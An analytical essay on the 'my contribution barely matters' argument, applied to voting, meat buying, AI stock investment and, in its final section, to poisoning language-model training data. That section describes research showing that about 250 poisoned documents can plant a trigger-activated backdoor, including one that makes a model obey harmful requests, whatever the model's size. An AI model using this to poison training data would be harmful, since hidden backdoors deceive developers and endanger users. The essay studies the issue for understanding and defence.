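# When "my contribution barely matters" fails: small inputs in AI safety reasoning

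## The argument and its premises

The negligible-contribution argument is the inference from "my input is a tiny part of the whole" to "whether I make it hardly matters". People apply it to voting, household carbon emissions and eating meat. *Inefficacy, Pre-emption and Structural Injustice* (Venkatesh, 2023) uses these three cases to introduce the problem that many acts together produce an outcome that matters morally, while each act alone seems to make no difference to it. In discussions of artificial intelligence, the same inference appears wherever many texts, people or companies contribute to one result. Some people use it to excuse an act, such as buying shares in an AI company, and others use it to dismiss a danger, such as a few malicious documents in a huge body of training text.

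The argument is stated plainly in *Ethical AI investments*, a discussion on the web forum LessWrong. One participant had sold shares in Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and Meta after watching an interview about the dangers of AI, and asked whether any ethical AI investments existed. Another replied that, for anyone not investing a very large amount, "it's reasonable to round the effect of your investment choices to zero". Someone who buys shares on the stock exchange normally buys them from another shareholder, so the company doesn't receive the money. The purchase can affect the company's AI work only through the share price, and a private investor's trade probably moves that price by less than a cent. Many ordinary savers own shares in AI companies without having chosen to. According to *Investing in light of AI risk*, nearly 30% of a standard Vanguard fund that tracks the S&P 500 index consists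 of AI laboratories and the hardware and infrastructure companies around them.

In steps, the argument runs:

1. My input is a small share of the total.
2. A small share has a small effect.
3. A small effect gives me little reason to act or to refrain.

The argument concludes that it hardly matters whether I make the input. Its first premise is usually true and easy to check, since a share is one input divided by the total of all inputs of its kind. The other two premises need more support than they usually get.

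Premise 2 is an empirical claim about how inputs combine, and the investment discussion shows some of the work needed to establish it. A critic objected that a low probability of impact does not make the expected impact negligible. The participant who had proposed rounding to zero then tried to estimate the effect, assuming that selling $300,000 of Microsoft stock lowers the share price by one cent for a month, and that a lower price hurts the company mainly by raising its borrowing costs. If a $200 fall in the share price would raise Microsoft's interest rate by two percentage points, a one-cent fall raises it by a ten-thousandth of a point. On debts of $60 billion, that comes to $60,000 a year, or $5,000 for the month. If a tenth of the company's spending goes to AI, the sale takes about $500 away from AI work, or roughly a sixth of a cent for each dollar of stock sold.

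These figures are guesses, and the participant admitted that the error bars were larger than the result. Even the direction of the effect is uncertain, because Microsoft was buying back more shares than it issued and a lower price might have saved it money. Still, for one private holder of Microsoft stock at that time, premise 2 looks about right, given how imprecise any such estimate must be.

A small holding would not be enough to show that its effect is small, because the effect also depends on the company's finances. Another participant in the same discussion thought that the largest technology companies were already spending as much on AI as they usefully could, and that investing directly in a private AI company would be much worse. ashl wrote *ashl's Shortform* when even Google was raising money and large companies could not build enough data centres without borrowing, and judged the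 link from share purchases to AI spending "more concrete this year" than before. The effect of an investor's holding could therefore have grown even if its share of the market stayed the same.

Premise 3 is a claim about value, and the word "small" tends to change meaning here. In premise 2 it means small compared with the whole. To support premise 3 it has to mean small in itself, or at least small compared with the sacrifice involved in acting differently. One hundred-millionth of a harm that kills a billion people is ten deaths, which nobody would call negligible in another setting. Glover (2003), in *Nie ma znaczenia, czy postąpię tak czy inaczej*, the Polish translation of an essay first published in English in 1975, traces the mistake to the scale people measure against. A donation that saves one life seems trivial beside world hunger, although the same person would think saving one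 life important if they weren't comparing it with the millions who are hungry. Pomona College's *Making No Difference* (2021), lecture notes on the essay, gives Glover's English term for this, a "size illusion".

A better version of premise 3 compares the small effect with other small effects. The participant who proposed rounding to zero also argued that the benefits of having more money probably outweigh an imperceptible push to AI research. ashl makes the stronger claim that the choice of shares matters so little compared with a person's career or donations that holding technology stocks and donating could plausibly do more than a hundred times as much good as avoiding those stocks. This may well be correct, but the investment still does some harm that something else has to outweigh. The argument therefore depends on the donation actually taking place, and it doesn't apply to an investor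 who keeps the gains.

### Four claims that sound alike

"My contribution barely matters" can mean at least four things. Glover's essay separates "it will make no significant difference" from "it will make no difference at all", and divides the second into "someone else will do it" and "one person changes nothing". A slightly finer division is useful for AI because each claim needs a different kind of evidence.

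The premise *my share is small* is about a ratio, not about consequences. Kagan (2011) writes in *Do I Make a Difference?* that a person's share of a total result "has no particular connection at all to the actual results" of that person's own act.

*My marginal effect is small.* The marginal effect is the difference between the outcome with an input and the outcome without it, all other inputs held fixed. In Glover's example, someone leaves an electric heater on during a power shortage, so the whole community goes without electricity for a hundredth of a second longer. The effect is real, although nobody could notice it. Premise 3 is supposed to settle whether it matters.

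*My chance of making a difference is small.* Here the effect may be very large, as when a single vote decides an election, but it is unlikely to happen. The act's expected value, which is the size of the effect multiplied by its probability, can still be considerable. *Five Fallacies of Collective Harm* (2021), a philosopher's blog post, calls the error of treating a tiny chance as no chance "rounding to zero".

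*Someone else would do it anyway* is a claim about replaceability, the degree to which others would supply an input if one contributor withheld it. It has little to do with size. Venkatesh points out that an act can have a big impact on the world and still make no difference to the outcome, because another person would otherwise have had a similar impact. The claim also replaces the assumption behind the marginal effect, that everyone else's inputs stay as they are, with a prediction about other people. Such predictions are easy to overstate. *EAs forgot what marginal means*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, criticizes people for declaring a particular future "inevitable" before it has happened and then measuring their own "marginal" choices from there, which the post describes as speculation.

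All four claims appear in the short exchange about Microsoft shares. The amount is small (share), and the price does not detectably move (marginal effect). The critic who brought up low probability was attacking a claim about chance, and the other participant replied that the claim had always been about the expected effect. Someone else then suggested that large institutional investors might immediately correct the price after any small trade, which is a form of replaceability. A person can accept any one of these claims and reject the others, and evidence for one is not evidence for the others. If institutional investors do cancel out small trades, that would excuse a fairly large private investor as well as a tiny one, but not an investor whose money goes directly to a start-up.

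### Ten people and a pond

The response function *f(k)* gives the outcome when *k* inputs are made, and so connects an input's share to its effect. Suppose ten people live around a pond with 1,000 fish in it, and each has one can of solvent to get rid of. Let *f(k)* be the number of fish that die when *k* people pour their cans into the pond. If nobody pours, no fish die, and if all ten pour, all the fish die. Each person's share of the solvent is one tenth. The average effect, which is the total effect divided by the number of inputs, is 1,000 / 10 = 100 fish per can.

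None of this settles what the tenth can does when the other nine people have poured theirs. That is the marginal effect *f(10) − f(9)*, and it depends on the chemistry of the pond:

| How the cans combine | Deaths with nine cans | Deaths with ten cans | Marginal effect of the tenth can |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum: every can kills 100 fish | 900 | 1,000 | 100 |
| At least five: fewer than five cans kill nothing, five or more kill everything | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0 |
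| Only one: a single can kills everything | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0 |
| All ten: nothing dies until the last can goes in | 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

The share and the average effect are the same in every row, while the marginal effect ranges from zero to the whole catastrophe. Premise 2 therefore holds in the middle two rows when nine others have poured, but that is because the pond is already dead, which has little to do with the tenth can being a small part of the total. Philosophers call this overdetermination, meaning that more inputs are present than the outcome needs, so removing any one changes little. The effect of the same can depends on how many others pour. Someone who pours kills all 1,000 fish if exactly four others pour in the pond that needs at least five cans, or if nobody else pours in the pond that needs only one.

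It follows that a test of one input at one level can mislead. A person who tries a single can in the five-can pond, sees no dead fish and concludes that solvent is harmless commits what *Five Fallacies of Collective Harm* calls the first-increment fallacy, generalising from the first step in a sequence when that step is not representative. The arithmetic also limits how far such a conclusion could be true. Pour the cans one after another and add up the marginal effects:

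[*f(1) − f(0)*] + [*f(2) − f(1)*] + … + [*f(10) − f(9)*] = *f(10) − f(0)* = 1,000.

When the changes at each step are added together, the intermediate values cancel, leaving the difference between the first and last outcomes. If ten steps add up to 1,000 deaths, at least one of them accounts for 100 or more, so the cans in the sequence cannot all be harmless. This reasoning requires the outcome to have a definite value at each step, as a count of dead fish does. Venkatesh reports that the philosopher Julia Nefsky resists it for outcomes with vague boundaries, such as how badly a thirsty person suffers, where no single extra drop of water seems to help.

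The marginal effects are sure to add up to the total harm only when each can's effect is measured as the cans go in one after another. If each of the ten people instead asks what would have happened had they alone not poured, the answers need not add up to the total. In the five-can pond, each person can truthfully say that the fish would have died anyway, so the ten marginal effects add up to zero although 1,000 fish are dead. In the pond that needs all ten cans, each can made the difference between no deaths and 1,000, so the marginal effects add up to 10,000, ten times the number of fish in the pond. The totals can differ from the actual harm because a marginal effect is a comparison between two outcomes, not a share of the harm.

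Some philosophers argue that a collective harm can be divided among the acts that produce it. Glover imagines 100 armed bandits who raid a village of 100 people, each with a bowl of 100 beans. The week before, each bandit robbed one villager. The bandits now have scruples, so each takes a single bean from every bowl. No villager could notice the loss of one bean, yet all of them go hungry. Glover concludes that where harm is a matter of degree, an act whose effect is too small to notice still causes a fraction of the noticeable harm, so if 100 such acts produce the harm, each causes a hundredth of it. He calls this the principle of divisibility and does not extend it to elections, where a vote has no effect on who wins unless it is decisive.

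Kagan discusses a more general form of the idea, in which each of *n* contributors is responsible for 1/*n* of the bad result, and rejects it as creative bookkeeping that no longer measures what difference an act makes. Where effects add up, as with the beans or the first row of the pond table, dividing by *n* gives each person's marginal effect exactly. In the other three rows, it gives 100 fish, but the tenth can's marginal effect is 0 or 1,000.

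### Where the question arises in AI

Two of the settings where AI researchers and companies encounter this argument involve the text a language model learns from. Before training, software splits that text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In pretraining, the model predicts each next token in a very large body of text, often trillions of tokens long, and an algorithm repeatedly adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the correct token slightly more probable. Developers then fine-tune the model by training it further on a much smaller set of chosen examples, for instance to make it follow instructions or refuse dangerous requests.

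The other two settings concern the companies and their suppliers. A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose models of its time, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. Training these models takes enormous computing power, so only a few companies do it at once, and no single company's share is tiny. When such a company says that its conduct changes little, it usually relies on the claim that others would do the same anyway.

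In all four settings the share is fairly easy to work out, and the response function is the hard part:

- In data poisoning, an attacker places texts in a model's training data in order to change its behaviour, and the question is whether a few documents can do this among many millions.
- With rare training examples, nobody need intend any harm, and the question is whether a model handles one unusual case differently because that single example was in its training data.
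- In a race between laboratories, one developer among several has to judge whether slowing down, or joining in, would change what its rivals do.
- In the market for computing power, one buyer or supplier of chips has to judge whether its part of the total changes how much AI development takes place, or how soon.

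## Thresholds and small chances of a large effect

At the pond where five cans of solvent kill all the fish, a person with a can usually doesn't know how many of the other nine people will pour theirs. The can makes a difference only if exactly four of them do. If every number from zero to nine is equally likely, the chance of exactly four is one in ten. A one-in-ten chance of killing 1,000 fish is an expected loss of 100 fish, the same as the average effect.

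Several philosophers have used this kind of calculation against premise 2, the claim that a small share has a small effect. In *The inefficacy objection to consequentialism and the problem with the expected consequences response*, Budolfson (2018) collects versions of it by Peter Singer, Derek Parfit, Alastair Norcross, Allan Gibbard and Shelly Kagan, but rejects the calculation himself. Most of these versions are meant to defend consequentialism, the view that the rightness of an act depends only on its consequences. Consequentialists cannot condemn an act that makes no difference, so they particularly need to show that buying meat or wasting fuel does make a difference, at least in expectation.

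Singer imagines that one fewer large chicken unit operates for every 10,000 people who become vegetarians. A new vegetarian then has a 1 in 10,000 chance of saving 100,000 birds a year, which Singer considers as good as the certainty of saving ten. Norcross supposes that each American eats 25 chickens a year and that the industry breeds 250,000 fewer birds only when 10,000 Americans give up chicken. One person's chance of making the difference is 1 in 10,000, so the expected saving is 25 chickens, the number that person would have eaten.

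### A butcher who reorders by the crate

Kagan works through the mechanism in most detail. A butcher pays no attention to single sales, but whenever 25 chickens have gone he orders another crate of 25, and the farm raises and kills 25 more. On a first estimate, a customer who buys one chicken has a 24 in 25 chance of changing nothing and a 1 in 25 chance of causing an order for 25 birds:

1/25 × 25 = 1 chicken.

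The expected effect is the same as if the butcher phoned the farm after every sale.

Kagan then corrects this first estimate's implication that only the 25th customer matters. If exactly 25 people buy chickens that day, each of them made a difference, because the order would not have gone out if any one of them had not bought a chicken. If 67 people buy, none of them made a difference, not even the customer who bought the 50th chicken and set off the second order, because the next customer would have set it off instead. A customer makes a difference only if the day's total is an exact multiple of 25. Someone with no idea of the total should put the chance of that at 1 in 25, so the expected effect is still one chicken.

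The threshold need not be 25. If the butcher orders *T* chickens after every *T* sales, the customer has a 1 in *T* chance of causing an order for *T*. The order must roughly match the sales that triggered it, and the butcher has a commercial reason to make sure it does, because otherwise he would run out of chickens or be left with some that rot.

Kagan accepts one exception, for a customer who knows for certain that orders go out at multiples of 25 and that 66 other chickens will sell that day. This customer knows that buying a 67th changes nothing, so consequentialists have no objection to the purchase, apart from any influence it has on other people.

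The expected harm also has to be weighed against what the buyer gains, which is the subject of premise 3. Aylsworth and Pham (2020), in *Consequentialism, Collective Action, and Causal Impotence*, adapt a case of Norcross's in which a restaurant tortures and kills a puppy for every ten orders of a chocolate mousse. Each order has a 1 in 10 chance of triggering this, so ordering the mousse has worse expected consequences than ordering a vegan chocolate bar only if the harm to the puppy is more than ten times the extra pleasure of the mousse. That condition is easily met here, but they conclude that threshold reasoning cannot give a fully general answer about what to do.

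### What an even spread of possibilities assumes

The pond and the butcher are instances of one formula. Let *N* be the number of people who could act, so that each of them faces *N* − 1 others, and let *P(k)* be the probability that exactly *k* of those others act. If *k* others act, one more act changes the outcome from *f(k)* to *f(k+1)*. The expected marginal effect is the sum of these changes, each multiplied by its probability:

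expected marginal effect = Σ *P(k)* × [*f(k+1) − f(k)*], for *k* from 0 to *N* − 1.

If every value of *k* is equally likely, each *P(k)* is 1/*N*, and the sum becomes

(1/*N*) × {[*f(1) − f(0)*] + [*f(2) − f(1)*] + … + [*f(N) − f(N−1)*]} = [*f(N) − f(0)*] / *N*.

The intermediate values cancel, as they did when the cans went into the pond one by one, leaving the average effect of all *N* acts. Gibbard used the same cancellation in 1971 in a passage, quoted by Budolfson, about people who secretly use gas while the supply is under strain.

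The result holds for any response function, with one threshold or many, so it gives 100 fish in all four ponds. But it depends on the doubtful assumption that every value of *k* is equally likely. *Utilitarianism and voting* uses such a flat distribution to illustrate an election with 1,001 voters, and calls the distribution very unrealistic.

Suppose 1,000 people can each perform some act. If at least 500 do, they cause 1,000 units of harm; otherwise they cause none. One person's act makes a difference only if exactly 499 of the other 999 people act. The table gives the expected harm of that act under several beliefs about how many of the others will act. Where the belief is a normal distribution, or bell curve, about 95% of the probability lies within two standard deviations of the centre.

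| Belief about how many others will act | Chance of exactly 499 | Expected harm of one more act |
|---|---|---|
| Every number equally likely | 1 in 1,000 | 1 unit |
| Normal around 500, standard deviation 20 | about 1 in 50 | about 20 units |
| Normal around 300, standard deviation 20 | about 6 in a trillion trillion | practically none |
| Normal around 300, standard deviation 100 | about 1 in 1,800 | about 0.55 units |
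| 90% sure of "around 300, standard deviation 20", otherwise no idea | about 1 in 10,000 | about 0.1 units |

In every row the person's share is one thousandth and the average effect if everyone acts is 1 unit, but the expected harm ranges from 20 times that average to almost nothing. The last three rows share a best guess of about 300, so distance from the threshold is not enough to make the act negligible. The person also has to be very sure of the forecast, because even a 10% chance that it is no good brings the expected harm back to a tenth of the average.

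Kagan's customer needs to assume much less. The butcher's thresholds come every 25 sales, so only the day's position within the current crate matters. If daily sales follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 20, the chance that one more purchase completes a crate is almost exactly 1 in 25, wherever the distribution is centred. The same forecast can rule out a single threshold 200 acts away, but it can't show how close the total will be to completing a crate. The expected effect of one act is close to the average when the thresholds are close together relative to the uncertainty about the total, but it can be almost anything when they are far apart.

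### The chance of a decisive vote

An election has a single threshold, and researchers have estimated the chance that one vote crosses it. Gelman, Silver and Edlin (2012), in *What is the probability your vote will make a difference?*, made their estimate a week before the 2008 US presidential election, using forecasts based on the latest polls. For each state, they multiplied the probability that the state would be needed to win the election by the probability that its vote would be tied if it were. The chance was highest in New Mexico, Virginia, New Hampshire and Colorado, at about 1 in 10 million. *Estimating the Probability of Events That Have Never Occurred* gives about the same figure for close national elections such as the one in 1992, with the chance varying by a factor of about ten among states.

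The philosopher Jason Brennan got a very different result in an example that Barnett (2020) tries to answer in *Why You Should Vote to Change the Outcome*. In the example, a candidate's victory is worth $33 billion to the public, and each of 122,293,322 voters has a 50.5% probability of supporting this candidate. The expected value of one vote for the candidate is then $4.77 × 10⁻²⁶⁵⁰. The model treats each vote as an independent draw with the same known probability. With so many draws, the chance variations almost cancel out, and a tie lies about 110 standard deviations from the expected result. This is the third row of the table on a much larger scale, with a very narrow peak slightly to one side of the threshold.

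In *Casting the decisive vote*, Ord objects that Brennan in effect assumes a close election that is not tied, and then finds that a tie is improbable. If the centre of the peak could lie anywhere from 40% to 60%, the chance of a decisive vote returns to about 1/*n*, where *n* is the number of voters. Experience also counts against Brennan's model. In 1985, control of the upper house in the Australian state of Victoria came down to a single vote, in an election with 2,461,708 voters.

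Ord then derives a minimum for this chance by assuming only that the probability distribution over a candidate's vote share has a single peak. The peak can't lie on both sides of 50%, so on at least one side the probability never falls as the vote share approaches 50%. That side covers about *n*/2 possible results, and its total probability is at least *p*, the underdog's chance of winning. The probability at 50% is lowest if that side is flat, in which case it is *p* ÷ (*n*/2), or 2*p*/*n*. If the underdog has a 10% chance of winning, each voter therefore has at least a 1 in 5*n* chance of deciding the election.

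This minimum is useful outside elections too. In the example with 1,000 people, imagine someone whose beliefs about the total have a single peak, and who gives at least a 10% chance to crossing the threshold and at least a 10% chance to staying below it. That person must expect one more act to do at least about 0.2 units of harm. The expected harm can be close to zero only if the person is almost certain which side of the threshold the total will fall on.

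Whether voting is worth the trouble depends on the stakes as well. Barnett writes *b* for the average benefit per citizen if the better candidate wins, so that the total benefit for *N* citizens is *b* × *N*. A decisive vote makes or breaks a tie, which is worth half a victory. If the chance of casting one is at least 1/*N*, the expected benefit is at least

½ × (*b* × *N*) × (1/*N*) = ½*b*.

The US government collects about $10,000 a year in taxes for each citizen, and Barnett supposes that one candidate would spend it 5% more efficiently. That is worth $500 per citizen, so a vote for this candidate has an expected value to the public of at least $250, whatever the size of the electorate. The voter needs good grounds to think that this candidate is better. Chappell, in *Nefsky on Tiny Chances and Tiny Differences* (2020), notes that critics of voting often turn to doubts about which candidate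 is better, a separate argument that would apply even to a vote certain to be decisive.

For many voters the chance is negligible. Gelman, in *A new argument for estimating the probability* (2024), a blog post on the proof, expects 15 to 20 million Californians to vote in a presidential election and puts the probability of a tie there at much less than 1 in 20 million. Ord adds that if California came down to one vote, the Republicans would very probably have won overwhelmingly in the rest of the country, so California's result would not matter. For a Californian who votes only to change who becomes president, premise 2 is correct.

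### Buffers between the buyer and the farm

Budolfson thinks that consumers are often in the Californian's position. In his main example, a man called Richard prints 20,000 paper T-shirts at the start of every month. He always sells between 14,000 and 16,000 of them, and a neighbour buys the rest to burn in a stove. Richard would print 25,000 the following month only if he sold more than 18,000, and anyone who knows how the business works can see that sales will not come near that number. If monthly sales follow a normal distribution around 15,000 with a standard deviation of 500, the chance that one purchase triggers the larger print run is about 1 in 80 billion, and the expected effect is less than a ten-millionth of a shirt. On the reasoning of Singer, Norcross and Kagan, by contrast, a customer would seem to have a 1 in 5,000 chance of causing 5,000 more shirts, or one shirt in expectation.

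Real supply chains have buffers too. Shops and wholesalers sell out-of-date meat for dog food or animal feed, so a small change in what customers buy need not reach the farm. Budolfson argues that a modest buffer is enough, provided it is reliable. He also denies that a rare trigger must have a large effect to make up for its rarity. He thinks that even if one purchase somehow raised the price of cattle by a cent, ranchers would hardly change their herd sizes, because they tend to raise as many animals as their land and budget allow.

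Hedden replies in *Consequentialism and Collective Action* that buffers move the thresholds farther apart but don't remove them. Ranchers may keep the same herds this year whatever the price, but lower profits leave them with less capital next year, and may deter newcomers or push some existing ranchers into raising sheep. Over that longer period, a purchase that does make a difference could make a large one. Hedden also stresses that the T-shirt customer knows both the threshold and the sales record. An ordinary shopper has little idea how many chickens the world eats or where the thresholds lie, and Hedden thinks industry experts could not locate them even roughly.

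Hedden concedes that someone can know demand is far from the threshold without knowing either number. This could happen if a seller arranged production so that demand never came near the threshold. A global market with many independent producers seems unlikely to work that way, since none of them controls total output. The expected effect of a purchase also doesn't have to be as large as the average effect. If a chicken's suffering outweighs the pleasure of eating 100 chickens, an expected increase of 0.01 chickens per purchase is enough to make buying one wrong on consequentialist grounds.

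Hedden seems to have the stronger argument about chickens, since knowing that buffers exist falls well short of knowing that demand is nowhere near a threshold. But Budolfson seems to have the stronger argument about method. As Hedden agrees, no calculation can show without empirical evidence that the expected effect equals the average, and a purchase from a small, well-understood business may have practically no effect. Hedden also accepts that consequentialism permits an act when the person knows that no threshold is near, and gives an example in which this is plainly the right answer. It would be a disaster if nobody produced food, yet most people may do other work because they know that food production is not about to fail for lack of one more farmer.

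Chappell doubts that consumers can be so confident in a buffer, because that confidence requires demand to be stable or at least highly predictable. People who are considering giving up meat for moral reasons have reason to wonder how many others are about to do the same. Chappell also argues that a buffer strong enough to make one person's choice ineffective would make the group's choices ineffective too. If the people who would change their habits when morality required it are too few to break through the buffer, then all of them together are as powerless as each one alone, and consequentialism is not giving individuals advice that defeats their common purpose. If there are enough of them, Chappell sees no basis for being so confident that the buffer will hold.

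The reply is convincing when too few people are willing to refuse, but less so when enough are. Suppose a harm stops if 500 out of 1,000 people refuse to take part. About 300 will refuse in any case, and the other 700 would refuse if they thought it would do any good. If each of the 700 is nearly certain that the others will keep taking part, each one's refusal has practically no expected effect. They all act on that forecast and so make it true, although together they could easily have stopped the harm.

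### Acts that seem to have no chance at all

The calculations so far require that some single act could carry the total across a threshold. Julia Nefsky denies this for outcomes with vague boundaries, such as thirst. Venkatesh quotes her version of Parfit's case, in which 10,000 people each have a pint of water and 10,000 men in the desert are suffering from intense thirst. The water will go to the men by cart and be shared equally among them. All the pints together would relieve their suffering, but a single pint gives each man at most one extra drop. On her view, no single pint has any chance of making the men feel better. If she is right, *f(k+1) − f(k)* is zero for every *k*, and a single contribution has no expected effect, whatever the contributor believes others will do.

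Kagan argues that such cases cannot exist. He imagines a torture machine with 1,000 switches, each of which adds too little current for the victim to notice. With all the switches off, the victim answers no when asked "are you in pain?" If turning on one more switch never changed how the victim feels, it would never change the answer, and the victim would still answer no with all 1,000 switches on. But by then the victim is in agony and answers yes. At least one switch must therefore have made a difference, even if the victim only went from reporting mild discomfort ten times in a hundred to eleven. Someone comparing two neighbouring settings could easily miss a change that small.

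According to Venkatesh, Nefsky responds that Kagan has run into the sorites paradox. Adding one grain of sand never seems to create a heap, yet heaps exist. She regards this as an unsolved puzzle, not a tool for refuting other people. Hedden discusses two of her other objections, that the victim's answers might reflect something besides the pain, such as damage to the body, and that a state can feel different from the one before it without feeling worse.

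Hedden offers a repair that doesn't rely on what the victim reports. If one state is exactly as painful as a second, and the second is exactly as painful as a third, then the first is exactly as painful as the third. So a series of states that begins with no pain and ends in agony must include at least one step where the pain differs. The victim may be unable to tell which step it is, just as two people can differ in height by less than anyone can measure. Chappell takes a similar view in *Apparent Vagueness and Graded Harms* (2013), arguing that either many of the contributions make very small differences or a few trigger large ones, and that the two possibilities are much the same in expected value.

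This seems right for pain that varies only in intensity. Hedden shows that it does not cover every case, because two outcomes can be "on a par", meaning that neither is better but they are not exactly equal. A job in philosophy and a job in journalism may be on a par if an extra $100 for the philosopher would not settle the choice. In Hedden's variant of the torture machine, each switch makes the pain more intense but also changes it from burning to throbbing or back. The two kinds of pain are so hard to compare that no setting is worse than the one before, yet the last setting is far worse than the first. Climate change may have this structure, since a slight change in emissions can harm some people and benefit others.

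Someone at this machine knows that flipping one more switch will not make the outcome worse than it would have been. Yet the averaging argument still has some force. If every number of other people flipping their switches is equally likely, each intermediate outcome is as probable whether this person flips or not. The only difference is that flipping carries a 1 in *n* chance of the worst outcome, while refraining carries a 1 in *n* chance of the best, where *n* is the number of people. Prospectism, a theory of choice, permits an act only if it has the highest expected value on some consistent way of settling the unclear comparisons. It forbids flipping here, but would permit it if the person knew exactly how many others would flip. A rival theory permits flipping in both cases.

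Expected value fails completely in one of Hedden's cases, where infinitely many people each have a switch. If finitely many people flip theirs, everyone spends eternity in heaven, and if infinitely many do, everyone goes to hell. No single flip can turn a finite number into an infinite one, so each person has no chance of making things worse, and consequentialism permits everyone to flip. Hedden is not much troubled by this because people have no settled judgment about such a case and the collective problems they actually face are finite.

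### Too weak or too strong

Even where a chance exists, the expected-value reply may give the wrong verdicts. Nefsky, in *Climate Change and Individual Obligations*, compares two drivers. Ms. Lavish heats an indoor swimming pool, flies constantly and takes her SUV out most Sundays for fun. Ms. Green lives in a tiny apartment, hardly travels, and once in a while drives an old car to the woods to go hiking. Nefsky stipulates that one drive by each woman produces the same emissions and the same pleasure, and that both women have equally good alternatives, so the two drives have the same expected value. If the expected harm is too small to make Lavish's drive wrong, the reply is too weak. If it is large enough, Green's rare outing is wrong too, which Nefsky finds implausibly strict.

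Nefsky suspects that the harm is too small. If a drive pushes emissions over some threshold, other people's emissions would have done the same an instant later. John Broome, a philosopher who defends the expected-value reply, answers that in a chaotic atmosphere a difference of an instant can change where a storm strikes or how severe it is. But Nefsky points out that such a change is as likely to be for the better as for the worse. She accepts one remaining possibility, that global emissions peak exactly at a threshold, so that one fewer drive would have kept them below it. This is much like the butcher's sales for a day ending on an exact multiple of 25. Such a peak is very unlikely, but the expected harm is small only if the harm at stake is also limited.

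According to Venkatesh, Broome estimates the expected harm of a drive in an SUV at $1. If that is about right, a drive that gives its owner $10 worth of pleasure passes the test, whether the owner is Lavish or Green, and Lavish can repeat it every Sunday. Nefsky would prefer an obligation to keep one's emissions low enough over time, but she acknowledges that a committed consequentialist can accept the same verdict for both women. Her dilemma mainly challenges the step from an expected harm to a judgment of right and wrong. It gives less support to the claim that the harm is negligible, since $1 a drive adds up over a lifetime.

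### Tiny chances of enormous stakes

If a 1 in 10 million chance can justify a trip to the polling station, much smaller chances might seem to justify almost anything if someone claims the stakes are large enough. The philosopher Nick Bostrom called this problem Pascal's mugging, after a mugger who asks for a wallet and promises an astronomically large reward in return. *Ethical Theory Spring 2022* (2022), a set of course notes from Pomona College, raises it as an objection to the case for voting, on the grounds that even a minuscule probability of an extreme outcome would have to govern a person's decisions.

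Critics have made the same complaint about working on AI safety, where one person may have only a tiny chance of preventing a catastrophe. A common reply is that an AI catastrophe is quite likely, but some writers on AI safety think what matters is the probability that one person's work changes the outcome. Suppose a fair coin toss will decide humanity's fate, and a stranger offers to fix the result in exchange for a wallet. The 50% chance of disaster is no reason to believe the stranger. These writers think the probability that one person's work changes the outcome is high enough for many people, partly because only a few acquaintances separate them from the heads of AI companies and governments. The work could also make a catastrophe more likely, and an estimate has to subtract that chance.

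Voting differs from the mugging in two ways. First, polls, past results and actual near-ties support the 1 in 10 million estimate, while nothing supports the mugger's promise except the mugger's word. Second, a larger electorate raises the stakes of an election but lowers the chance that one vote decides it, so the expected value of a vote stays near an ordinary sum such as $250. The mugger can multiply the promised reward freely. An estimate of what one more person adds to AI safety would similarly need some basis for judging how many people's work it would take to change the outcome and how close the present effort is to that number.

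## Poisoned training data and why a fixed number can be enough

An attacker who places texts in a language model's training data also needs to know how many it takes to change the outcome. Researchers used to assume that the attacker needs a certain percentage of the data. Davies and Gal (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, call this a "common assumption". A 2024 experiment by Zhang and colleagues, for example, gave the attacker 0.1% of the training data. If the required percentage stays the same as models grow, larger training sets are safer because the attacker has to supply more text.

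A common rule is to train a model on about 20 tokens of text for each of its parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts. A model with 600 million parameters would learn from 12 billion tokens, and 0.1% of those would fill about 7,000 documents of 1,680 tokens each. For a model with 13 billion parameters and 260 billion tokens, the same percentage would fill about 155,000 documents. If the effect of poisoned documents depends on their share of the training data, a few hundred have only a small effect, as premise 2 claims, and that effect shrinks as models and their training data grow.

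### The same few documents in 72 models

In the full paper of the same title, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) kept the number of poisoned documents fixed while the models and their training data grew. They tested a backdoor, a behaviour that a trained model shows only when its input contains a particular trigger. A successful attack made the model write gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise.

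The researchers trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch on 20 tokens per parameter. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount. This gave eight combinations of model size and corpus size, with corpora ranging from 6 billion to 260 billion tokens. For each combination, they trained versions with 100, 250 and 500 poisoned documents scattered at random through the corpus. They trained each version with three random seeds, for 72 models in all.

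The researchers measured success by adding the trigger to 300 test prompts and recording how much the perplexity of the model's output rose. Perplexity is high when text is hard to predict, as gibberish is, and a rise of more than 50 meant noticeably garbled text. The attack failed with 100 documents but worked at every model size with 250 or 500, where the rise exceeded 200 by the end of training. At 1,680 tokens each, 250 documents total 420,000 tokens, which is 0.0035% of the 12 billion training tokens for the smallest model and 0.00016% of the 260 billion for the largest. The poisoned share therefore fell more than twentyfold with little change in the result.

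This attack seems to start working somewhere between 100 and 250 documents, but Souly and colleagues tested no numbers in between, so they can't say how sharp the threshold is. Adding or removing one document from a batch of 500 probably changes nothing. But one attacker can supply the whole batch, so the relevant effect is that of the batch, not of each document. A batch of 250 was enough to create a working backdoor, even though it made up only 0.00016% of the largest corpus.

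Model size and corpus size mostly grew together in these runs. Larger models learn from fewer examples, which could have hidden some dilution, the weakening of an input's effect as more unrelated training data is added. The extra runs with the two smaller models are evidence against this being the whole explanation, because at each size the attack worked about equally well across a fourfold range of clean data.

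Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, using a backdoor that switched the model's output from English to German. They resumed its training with 0.1% to 5% of the data poisoned, and the backdoor's success depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had been trained on. They also tested three saved versions of Pythia, taken a quarter of the way through training, halfway through and near the end. All three reached a high success rate after four batches of poisoned data, although the last had already been trained on four times as much clean text as the first.

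Souly and colleagues varied the amount of clean data most in their fine-tuning experiments. They gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, a backdoor that made it comply with harmful requests it would otherwise refuse. Increasing the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 had little effect on the number of poisoned examples needed, and the result was the same for OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo. With the language-switching backdoor, the attack's success rate passed 80% at between 50 and 90 poisoned examples, whether the dataset held 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples. Ninety examples are 9% of the smallest dataset and 0.09% of the largest.

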